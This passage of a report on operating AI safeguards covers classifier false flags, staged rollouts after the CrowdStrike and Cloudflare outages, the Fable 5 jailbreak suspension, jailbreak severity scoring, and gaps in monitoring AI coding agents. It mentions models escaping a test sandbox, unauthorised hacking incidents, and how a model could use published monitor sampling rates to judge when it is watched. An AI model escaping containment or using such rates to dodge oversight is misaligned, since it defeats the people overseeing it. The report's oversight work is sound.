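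Charging for blocked requests could disrupt coordinated attacks, as Anthropic intends, because attackers have far more requests blocked than honest users do. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past Anthropic's newest classifier design. At a hypothetical price of one cent each, that many blocked requests would cost $1,980, while a biologist with one request wrongly blocked each day would pay about $3.65 a year.

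The charge might discourage an amateur, but a government laboratory could easily afford $1,980, and a thief using a stolen API key wouldn't pay it at all. Honest users could also pay much more than a cent, because a single request may contain a long scientific paper. A better rule might give each account ten free blocked requests a day, charge for the rest, and refund the charge for any that a review finds harmless. Most honest users would never pay, and a large attack would cost almost as much as before.

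### Turning complaints into tests

A company can use every confirmed false flag to test the next version of its classifier. OpenAI already does something similar with misses. Testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor wrongly passed, and experts confirmed 132 cases, which the system card describes as a test set for judging the monitor. A company could build a matching set of harmless requests from appeals and test the classifier on both sets before each release.

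The harmless and harmful test sets need to resemble each other. If the harmless set contains a request to upload code to the user's own repository, the harmful set should contain a request to upload a stolen customer database to a stranger's server. Otherwise engineers could pass the harmless set by making the classifier more lenient. Some tests should also stay hidden from whoever trains the classifier, so that it doesn't just memorize the old complaints.

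Many reports will be hard to turn into tests. OpenAI tells users to leave out proprietary data and to describe the task briefly. This protects users, but the report may then lack the file that triggered the flag. Staff can retrieve the original from the logs if the user agrees and the company kept it, which it may not have done under a no-retention agreement. Complaints are also an unrepresentative sample, because programmers know how to file a bug report, while a nurse who gets a refusal may just close the app.

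Tests built only from old complaints also won't catch a new kind of mistake. Before Guardian's instructions changed in July, programmers would have had little reason to complain about blocked uploads to their own repositories, so such tests could easily have left those uploads out. The tests should also include actions that have always worked, such as the 300 that users perform most often. Uploading code would be near the top of that list for a programming agent, and running the list through the new instructions would have taken minutes.

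## Changing or withdrawing a safeguard in a hurry

When someone finds a way past a safeguard, attackers can use it until the fix arrives, which is a reason to change every route at once. But engineers have usually tested an urgent fix less than any other change, and a faulty fix sent everywhere can do more damage than the attackers would. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 200 harmful requests a day, about eight an hour, to the example service's usual 100 a day. A broken fix that refused everything would turn away 417,000 requests an hour to stop those eight, which only the most serious kinds of misuse could justify.

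### Protective updates that caused outages

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for signs of attack. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the software's list of suspicious behaviour skipped these stages. CrowdStrike classed them as data, not code, and designed them to respond quickly to new attacks.

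On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update of this kind to gather information about possible new attack techniques. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the fault. The new detection rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about each event, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never needed to look it up. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. An automatic checker, designed on the assumption that there would be 21 values, had approved the rule. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked, which made the company overconfident.

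CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's count, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Many computers kept restarting and crashing, so withdrawing the update didn't repair them. It took until July 29, ten days later, for about 99% of the Windows machines running the program to come back online.

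CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release, then sends it to successively larger groups, waiting after each one. Customers can also choose when and where to accept these updates. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July update to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, the update would still have crashed 85,000 computers, but engineers could have stopped it before it reached the rest.

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two outages of this kind within three weeks. Cloudflare (2025) traces the November 18 outage to a file its servers use to judge whether a request comes from a bot. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, a program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. That day, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and pushed it over the servers' limit of 200. Newer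 servers crashed, while older ones kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

Engineers were making the permissions change gradually, but the file it affected still went to the whole network at once. The gradual change made the fault harder to diagnose. Only the updated database machines produced bad files, so the network kept failing and recovering, and staff at first suspected an attack. Customers saw errors from 11:28 UTC, and most traffic recovered about three hours later, after engineers sent out an earlier version of the file. The remaining services took until 17:06 to recover.

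The outage on December 5 began when Cloudflare's engineers tried to protect customers from a security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). They gradually increased the amount of each request that Cloudflare's filter could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned it off with an emergency switch, using a separate system that changes every server within seconds. This seemed harmless because the tool didn't affect customers. But nobody had ever used the switch on the type of rule that ran the tool, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Servers returned errors for about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

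After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to roll out settings changes as carefully as software, but it hadn't finished the work by December. By May 2026, it was releasing most internal settings changes gradually, with automatic rollback. A server that receives a file it can't read now keeps using the last good one. Cloudflare's staff rely on the company's own products and could lose their tools in an outage, so it also built backup ways for engineers to reach 18 key services. More than 200 people practised using them in April.

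In the December outage, automatic alerts fired within three minutes, but engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse the change. If the change had gone first to a representative 1% of traffic and been reversed automatically after five minutes, about one five-hundredth as many requests would have failed.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had to withdraw it three days later. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico article (Cai and Haslett, 2026), reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on June 11. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to a government request for feedback.

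The next day, senior officials pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily, but he didn't agree. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The US government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

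Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) used a script to keep calling Fable 5 until he lost access at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Anthropic may have spent some of that time on legal questions rather than engineering. Even so, a company that might have to withdraw a model within an hour should practise doing it.

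Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which is good evidence that it stops that technique but little evidence that it blocks others. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so its praise for the original safeguards is awkward for the government's case. That praise also leaves it unclear how much the new classifier added.

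The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 to Anthropic's own apps, programming tool and API. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. If each cloud service received the model and the new classifier together, this order was sensible, because Fable 5 would not have been available anywhere without the classifier.

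Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figures. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained about tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The new classifier probably didn't cause the biology complaints, since Fable 5 had redirected most biology requests from the start.

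### Whether the finding justified withdrawal

Officials trusted the source of the report and thought Anthropic was responding too slowly. *Fable 5被封禁前24小时* (张), a Chinese account of the dispute, describes three rounds of calls in which officials asked Amodei to take the model down and fix the flaw with their help. One official called the export controls a last resort after hours of pleading. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation, supported the order and rejected the idea that the jailbreak was minor. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem.

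Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and says other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company warned that if every developer had to recall a model over a finding like this, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. A person close to Anthropic also disputed the claim of hours of pleading, and said the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat.

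Anthropic's later tests support its view of the severity. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that anyone could already use. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop attackers from doing what Amazon had shown. Anthropic had an interest in the results, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the tests. None of the officials quoted in these reports offered technical evidence against them.

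The government had a better argument about timing. On June 12, nobody could rule out that the technique would unlock something worse, and the company's first statement didn't mention the exploit code that the company described on June 30. The model was also only three days old, so most users could return to Opus 4.8 without much trouble. A pause of a day or two to test the technique would have been reasonable, but a suspension of almost three weeks is much harder to defend. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that cybersecurity experts were already urging the government to lift the ban by June 15.

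### What to return to when a fix goes wrong

Engineers can roll back a faulty checkout page to an old one that worked, but rolling back a faulty safeguard gives both users and attackers the answers it was blocking. If the safeguard was new, nothing takes its place. If it was an update to fix a vulnerability, the previous version is still vulnerable, and more people may know about it by then.

The risk of rolling back an update depends on what the update changed. Anthropic's August biology update allowed more requests, so rolling it back would have restored a stricter classifier and annoyed students. Rolling back the June hacking classifier would have reopened the hole that Amazon reported. Before each release, engineers should decide whether they can safely undo it, and prepare another response if they can't.

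Suppose the example service's old classifier catches 90 of the usual 100 harmful requests a day but none of the 200 that use the new jailbreak. An urgent update catches 90% of both kinds, but it also refuses 2% of harmless requests instead of the usual 0.05%. Engineers need 12 hours to fix the update. The table compares their options until then.

| Response | Harmless requests refused | Requests moved to an older model | Harmful requests the new model answers |
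|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty update | 100,000 | 0 | 15 |
| Return to the previous version | 2,500 | 0 | 105 |
| Record only | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Return to the previous version and give new free accounts an older model | 2,250 | 500,000 | 42 |
| Suspend the new model | 0 | 5,000,000 | 0 |

The fourth row uses the assumption from an earlier example that new free accounts send 10% of traffic and 60% of harmful requests. This option seems the best compromise here, because most people keep the new model and nobody loses service entirely. The real number of harmful answers would be higher than 42, since some attackers would move to paid accounts.

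A company can narrow access this way only if it already knows enough about its users to tell them apart. Anthropic couldn't distinguish foreign nationals from US citizens, so it had to cut off everyone. It could restore Mythos 5 sooner because that model went to a short list of organisations the company knew by name.

Recording only is the worst choice in the table, but it may be enough against misuse that takes many answers, such as the chip design work discussed earlier, if most of it can be detected from the records. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the system asks Claude whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful,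 and 94% of the high-priority ones. The true detection rate could be lower, because the stronger classifier also misses some misuse.

The method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. If the example service's 10 million daily requests came from 2 million conversations, staff would receive about 20,000 false flags a day and would have to review the most urgent first.

Suspending the new model is the only response that stops every harmful answer it would give, including those the classifier would miss. It makes most sense for a recent model with a good predecessor, because few customers depend on it yet.

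### Scoring a jailbreak

Engineers need a way to decide which jailbreaks justify these disruptions. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, and published a fuller draft within days. That draft, which seems to be the latest public version, covers only hacking. Anthropic defines the criteria as follows.

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
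- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and kinds of attack for which it works.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little work and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 without further scoring. Staff can raise the calculated level, for example if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that unlocks many kinds of attack gets level 4, and an attack example available in common tutorials gets level 0.

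The capability score depends on the date. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a model that could find it would have given attackers a great advantage, but any security scanner can find it now.

To see how the criteria work, suppose the example service scores each one from 0 to 4 and uses the invented rules below.

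| Total | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Any, if capability gain is 0 | 0 | Add the technique to the test set |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | Fix it in the next ordinary update |
| 5 to 8 | 2 | Start a two-day ramp as soon as a fix is ready, and search the logs for the technique |
| 9 to 12 | 3 | Use the fast procedure, and narrow access until the fix is ready |
| 13 to 16 | 4 | Narrow access or suspend the model within an hour, before a fix exists |

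On a Friday, an outside tester reports a jailbreak that makes the model find weaknesses in online shops. The model finds some that public scanners miss, but half its results are wrong and an expert has to sort them, so the jailbreak scores 2 for capability gain. It scores 3 for breadth because it works on several kinds of weakness, and 2 for ease because a user needs a few attempts and must build the attack separately. It scores 1 for discoverability because the tester spent three weeks finding the technique and has told nobody else. The total is 8, and the engineers prepare an ordinary two-day ramp.

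On Sunday, somebody posts the technique on a public forum. The jailbreak still does what it did on Friday, but many more people can now use it. Discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 11, so the engineers switch to the fast procedure and give new free accounts an older model.

Adding the scores can overstate the severity of some jailbreaks. A well-known jailbreak that works everywhere but barely improves on free tools would score 1 for capability gain and 4 on every other measure. Under the hypothetical rules, its total of 13 would put the whole model at risk of suspension, and staff couldn't lower the level. Multiplying the capability score by the others would avoid this, or the company could cap the level for any jailbreak with a capability gain of 1.

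Another problem is who does the scoring. Under Anthropic's draft, the Amazon finding would probably get level 0, because the company found no capability gain. The government disagreed about the finding's seriousness, so the criteria alone wouldn't have settled the dispute. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. Both sides would then have an assessment from someone other than the model's developer. CNAS also proposes four slightly different criteria, including whether a jailbreak still works during long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for this. One would be worth adding, because an agent that works for hours can carry out much more of an attack than a model giving a single answer.

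### A procedure that takes minutes

Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It doesn't say whether those fixes will go out in stages. They should, because even a very short canary can catch the worst faults.

Before the canary release, engineers should test the fix on known attacks, common harmless tasks and a sample of recent requests. The example service could then turn it on for 1% of accounts for five minutes, for 10% for the next ten minutes, and then for everyone. About 350 requests would reach the fix in the first five minutes. If it flags 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's newest classifier does, it will probably refuse none of the 350. If it wrongly refuses 2%, it will refuse about seven.

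The service could stop the rollout automatically if the fix refuses three or more of those requests. If requests are independent, this rule would catch the 2% fault 97% of the time and stop a good fix less than once in 1,000 attempts. A user repeating a blocked question could break that assumption, so it is safer to require refusals on at least three different accounts.

Catching smaller faults requires the ten-minute stage. A fix that refused 0.5% of requests would have only a one in four chance of triggering the rule in the first five minutes. But at 10% of accounts, it would refuse about 35 of the next 6,900 requests, compared with three or four for a good fix, so a limit of 12 refusals would almost always distinguish the two.

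This 15-minute delay would let about three harmful requests avoid the fix, even with the new jailbreak in circulation. If three is too many, the company should first narrow access or suspend the model, then roll out the fix in stages. Engineers can then test it under less pressure because attackers can no longer reach the model. For a less dangerous vulnerability, three extra harmful requests are acceptable because the staged rollout limits the effect of a faulty fix. If the fix made the model refuse everything, it would affect about 350 requests instead of 174,000 over 25 minutes.

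The 1% canary must include accounts from every route and every version of the server software. Cloudflare's December fault affected only customers on its older servers who used a particular set of rules, so a canary on newer servers would not have exposed it. Emergency changes to settings need the same stages as emergency changes to code, even when the settings seem to affect only internal tools.

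The automatic stop should restore the previous version without waiting for approval, including when the canary sends no data. This requires keeping the previous version running on some machines, because finding and testing an old file takes time. On November 18, Cloudflare's engineers started work at 13:37 on restoring the old bot file and had it ready at 14:24. If the previous version has a dangerous vulnerability, the stop should also restrict access to the model until someone decides what to do.

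Engineers must be able to reach the controls when the service is down. If an AI company's staff use its own model to write and check code, suspending the model in an emergency could also take away that help. Regular drills would show whether people can still work without the model, and whether the emergency switch works on every kind of safeguard.

An emergency fix should expire, perhaps after a week, unless it passes the tests required of an ordinary update. People who write a fix in a hurry will reasonably make it too broad, and they have little reason to return to it once the danger is over. Programmers who used Fable 5 after July 1 dealt with extra false positives from a stricter classifier for weeks. An expiry date would have forced Anthropic to show that the classifier was still worth those errors. To avoid bringing back the original vulnerability, the company should either have a narrower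 replacement ready before the fix expires or require a named manager to renew it.

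## Reporting how much a safeguard covers

People outside an AI company can't see its coverage table, so they depend on the figures it publishes. Often they get a single percentage, such as "our biology classifier covers 99% of traffic". That figure could describe a classifier that blocks dangerous requests on nearly every route, or one that only records its results and skips staff and contractors. The company needs to publish six other facts with the percentage so that readers can tell the difference.

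| What to state | Example | What readers could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| The total | 10 million requests a day, on all six routes | Whole routes left out of the count |
| The safeguard and its version | Biology classifier, version 4 | A cloud partner still running version 3 |
| The mode | Blocking | A classifier that only records, or checks only a sample |
| The dates | November 1 to 30 | A failure the month before |
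| The exemptions | Vetted laboratories, 20,000 requests a day | Customers the company chose to leave out |
| How the company checked | Daily trigger requests and a comparison with billing records | A classifier that is on in the settings but does nothing |

The total needs the most care because the company chooses what to include in it. If the example service's classifier blocks on every route except the vetted laboratories', its coverage is 99.8% with the laboratories in the total and 100% without them. Either figure is fair if the company explains which total it used. A forgotten route is also missing from the total, but the company doesn't know to mention it and may report 100% in good faith. Counting requests at the servers avoids this error.

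When a company reports a total, readers want to know what it covers, as questions to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar show. The office asked which period, models and kinds of test the company's first search for unauthorised hacking had covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones. The search had missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a better account of the wider search that followed. That search covered 481 million transcripts, including all those from the company's own red team, many from tests unrelated to hacking, and records from training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further case as serious as the four. Readers can judge this result more easily because they know roughly where Anthropic looked.

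### What 99.9% can hide

At 99.9% coverage, the example service still handles 10,000 requests a day, or 3.65 million a year, without the safeguard. How much this matters depends on which requests they are.

| Where the uncovered requests are | Harmful requests among them in a year |
|---|---|
| Spread at random over all traffic | About 37 |
| All traffic during a single failure of about nine hours | About 37, or more if attackers notice |
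| One small route that attracts half of all harmful use | About 18,250 |

In the last case, the safeguard runs on 99.9% of all requests but only half of the harmful ones. The company can't directly measure the share of harmful requests covered, since nobody labels them, but it can disclose whether the uncovered requests have something in common.

Uncovered use usually differs from covered use. A safeguard tends to be missing for a reason, such as unusual software or a special setting, and the people affected differ from everyone else. Attackers also look for unprotected routes. Anthropic's contractor platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day without biology classifiers. If the company's models handled a hypothetical 400 million exchanges a day in total, it could have truthfully reported 99.9% coverage throughout the eleven-month gap. Listing the largest uncovered groups, with their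 size and who belongs to them, would therefore help readers more than a more precise percentage.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it used a model to check 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic for signs of misalignment. These agents are AI systems that write and run software for OpenAI's staff. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and actions, and OpenAI's system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said that the unmonitored traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, and that it was working to close the gap.

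This is a good disclosure by industry standards. It names the monitor and the kind of traffic, and roughly describes what is missing. But bespoke setups probably differ from the rest of the company's work. A researcher may build one because an experiment needs unusual access or can't run on the standard system, and an agent there might have more opportunity to do damage. If staff ran a million coding sessions a day (again an invented number), 1,000 would go unmonitored. Readers would need to know what the agents in those sessions could access.

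The figure also covers only everyday coding traffic, so a high figure doesn't show how closely a company monitors its tests, or agents that do other kinds of work. OpenAI's later disclosure that models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown vulnerability prompted Anthropic to start its own search in July.

Anthropic's figures look much worse, partly because it published more detail. In February 2026, Anthropic listed internal monitoring among its protections against sabotage by its own models, and its Risk Report had an appendix on automatic monitoring of staff who use Claude Code. The August report added the sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic, which range from 100% down to 0.02%. The 0.2% rate, in a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, applies to internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use and doesn't fall into a category with a higher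 rate. The monitor that reads both prompts and answers also checks everything that the output-only monitor flags. According to ai.rud.is, it reads about half of the tokens from common agent software at some point.

Anthropic's 0.2% is the monitored share of the traffic that remains after Anthropic takes out the most common agent software, so it is not an average for the whole company. OpenAI's 99.9% is the monitored share of all its internal coding traffic. Because the totals differ, the two figures don't show that OpenAI monitors 500 times as much as Anthropic. A fair comparison would measure both rates against the same kind of total. Anthropic also excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, although it keeps logs of most of it.

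ai.rud.is goes further and argues that all the hacking incidents behind August's higher misalignment rating happened on the route sampled at 0.2%. This is doubtful, because the UK AI Security Institute ran the test that led to one of the main incidents, and Anthropic's own four incidents occurred in tests built by an outside partner. At the end of August, Anthropic gave a plainer explanation, admitting that its work on monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests, a few in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Outsiders could not have learned this from a rate for employees' everyday use.

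Coverage also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor catches. thezvi notes that Anthropic's second stage of filtering cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the correct flags. Losses at each stage multiply, so if a monitor reads 25% of agent actions, flags 80% of the harmful ones it reads, and a filter keeps 45% of those flags, people will see 9% of the harmful actions. A company should publish that final share, measured with planted examples, alongside the coverage figure. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, which is reassuring about obvious misbehaviour but doesn't show whether the monitor catches what employees overlook.

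Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear not to have published an equivalent figure. Google DeepMind has described the probes it runs in Gemini, but not their coverage across the company. The missing figures don't show that the three companies monitor less, but they do mean that Anthropic takes more criticism for its gaps, which gives the others little reason to publish theirs.

### The correction of the February report

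The contractor gap is a good test of self-reporting because Anthropic assessed the same risk while the gap existed. In February, Anthropic described its Risk Report as an assessment of all its activities, including models it runs only internally. The report listed real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, along with manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". The assessment did not cover the contractor platforms, where the classifiers were off and outside vendors did the vetting.

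In August, Anthropic disclosed the gap and raised February's rating to "low". The company deserves credit, since outsiders were unlikely to discover the gap and Anthropic could have reported only its current rating. But the disclosure came about four months after the gap closed in April. The reports also have a built-in delay, because each one leaves out the month before publication.

Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic found the gap. Also in April, an outsider told the company about the contractors who had obtained an API key through one of the same platforms. Anthropic's staff may have discovered the missing classifiers while investigating that tip, or they may have found the problem independently. The company should publish how it found the gap, because that would show whether its own checks work. If the discovery depended on a tip about something else, other gaps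 could last just as long.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed some of Anthropic's work during this period, but not the February Risk Report's chapter on biological weapons. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's interests. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted report on March 3, while the contractor gap was still open, and they found that it generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, covered the February Risk Report's chapter on automated research. For that review, Anthropic also shared an internal review of the report and some results of its monitoring for faster AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text afterwards, so outside review can change what a company publishes.

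The August report also had an outside review, again of a different chapter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, favourable reviews in general are weak evidence if the company could have stopped unfavourable ones. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

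Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment chapter. The Next Web reports that the model, Mythos 5, had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It noted its own conflict of interest and judged the chapter largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the chapter anyway. The review was useful because it exposed problems that readers of the public version couldn't have seen, but it wasn't independent, since Anthropic trains Claude and chose what it could search.

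Anthropic's rules allow for stronger checks. In April, Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats outside review as an aim for now and makes it part of the company's planned protections once its models can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Another goal for that stage is to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development. These logs would help with gaps in internal monitoring, but the contractor case shows that a company needs a complete list of routes well before then.

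The February report didn't mention the platforms, so even a closer reading would not have revealed the gap. To find it, a reviewer would have needed access to the servers' records, or at least permission to send trigger requests from a contractor's account. Anthropic allowed comparable access when a researcher from METR (2026) tested its monitoring of AI agents from inside the company. An outside biology reviewer could have found the gap by asking for one day's requests, grouped by platform, and the number that the classifiers had checked.

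Corrections can also come from employees. In February, Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of its policy, and let them ask informally about possible breaches. This makes it easier for an engineer who notices a strange setting to raise it before anyone knows whether it matters, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the setting.

### Whether to publish a gap

Disclosing a gap in a safeguard before it is closed can make the gap more dangerous. If Anthropic had announced in February that red-teaming contractors could question its models without biology classifiers, attackers would have learned that they could avoid the classifiers by getting that job. A company should therefore keep the location of a dangerous gap private until it has closed it. After that, it has much less reason for secrecy. It may still need to hide a technique that works elsewhere, but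 it can report that a classifier was off, for how long and for how many people.

Some weaknesses take much longer to fix. Anthropic withheld details of certain weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search engines and AI training data, where future models could learn about them. This seems reasonable, because several of its models didn't mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones, so secrecy may still offer some protection. The case for hiding sampling rates is weaker. A model could use a published rate to estimate its chance of being watched, but it would also need to know which rate applied to its current task, and the company can change the rates at any time.

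Publishing is useful mainly because other people can act on the information. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. A rival that reads about a setting that disabled both blocking and logging can check its own systems for a similar one. Customers can ask whether their own route had the problem, and researchers can question the company's conclusion that the harm was small. Publication also gives managers a reason to fix gaps early, since they may otherwise have to explain them publicly.

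When a company keeps gaps secret, readers also can't tell whether the withheld material is worse than the rest. thezvi treats the August report as moderately good news only on the assumption that Anthropic hasn't silently left out its worst failures. A company can reduce this doubt by saying how much it has withheld. Anthropic did so for the ten controls that protect its model weights. ai.rud.is notes that the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which. This tells readers that most of the controls have undisclosed limits, while giving little help to a thief. Claude suggested describing the missing incident abstractly, without the sensitive details, which would have served readers better than removing it entirely.

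A company could combine these approaches by giving an outside reviewer the full details of a gap immediately, publishing its approximate size while it is open, and publishing the rest within 30 days of closing it. Any longer delay should require the reviewer's agreement. Under this rule, the public would have learned about the contractor gap by the end of May instead of in mid-August.

### What the law would require

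Anthropic's Risk Reports are voluntary. The company addresses legal requirements in separate documents, so an omission from a Risk Report isn't automatically a breach of any law. Four sets of rules now deal with serious incidents at large AI developers, but most of them define an incident by the harm it causes, and the contractor gap caused no known harm.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it applied during the last months of the gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from someone tampering with or stealing model weights, or from a developer losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has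 materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A disabled classifier with no confirmed misuse does not meet this definition, so Anthropic would probably not have had to file an incident report.

Two other parts of SB 53 come closer to covering this gap. Every three months by default, large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The contractor platforms ran under a setting meant for internal use, so a summary might have included the gap once Anthropic had assessed it. But a lawyer could argue that 50,000 outside contractors are not internal users, and the public wouldn't see the summary anyway.

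SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. February's "very low" rating probably qualifies for that exception if nobody at Anthropic knew about the gap. Repeating the rating after discovering the gap would have been harder to defend. The law therefore gives a company good reason to correct an error in its next statement, but doesn't require it to announce promptly that the last one was wrong.

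New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours, and reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have counted a critical failure of a technical or administrative control as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. There would have been a strong case that eleven months without biology classifiers met that test. Later amendments brought the act's definition close to California's, so the same gap probably wouldn't count as an incident in New York either and would go unreported despite the shorter deadline.

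Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and broadly resembles the other two state laws. If its incident rules work the same way, developers would again not have to report a gap without known harm. But from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which could find such gaps. The audit's value will depend on whether the auditors start from the servers' records or only from the company's own list of routes. Even with good annual audits, a gap that opens at a random time will last six months on average before the next audit.

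The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as Anthropic has, can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. These deadlines, too, apply only when harm has occurred or probably occurred, so they wouldn't have applied to the contractor gap as Anthropic understood it.

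A second requirement in the code fits the gap much better. Each signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable, and must update the report if that explanation no longer holds. The discovery that a main safeguard had been off for 50,000 people, which led Anthropic to change its own risk rating, looks like such a case. The code is therefore the most likely of the four to bring the gap to a regulator's attention without waiting for an audit. However, the update is due within a reasonable time instead of a fixed number of days, and the AI Office doesn't have to publish it.

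Legislators could close this hole by requiring developers to report lapses in protection. For example, a developer could be required to tell the regulator within 15 days of discovering that a safeguard named in its safety framework had been off for more than a week or for more than 100,000 requests. The regulator could keep the report confidential until the developer fixed the problem. Even if Anthropic discovered the contractor gap on the last day of April, this rule would have required a report by May 15. The rule would produce many reports of harmless mistakes, but a short form with the dates, the number of requests and the cause would take little work once the developer had investigated.

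### A model coverage statement

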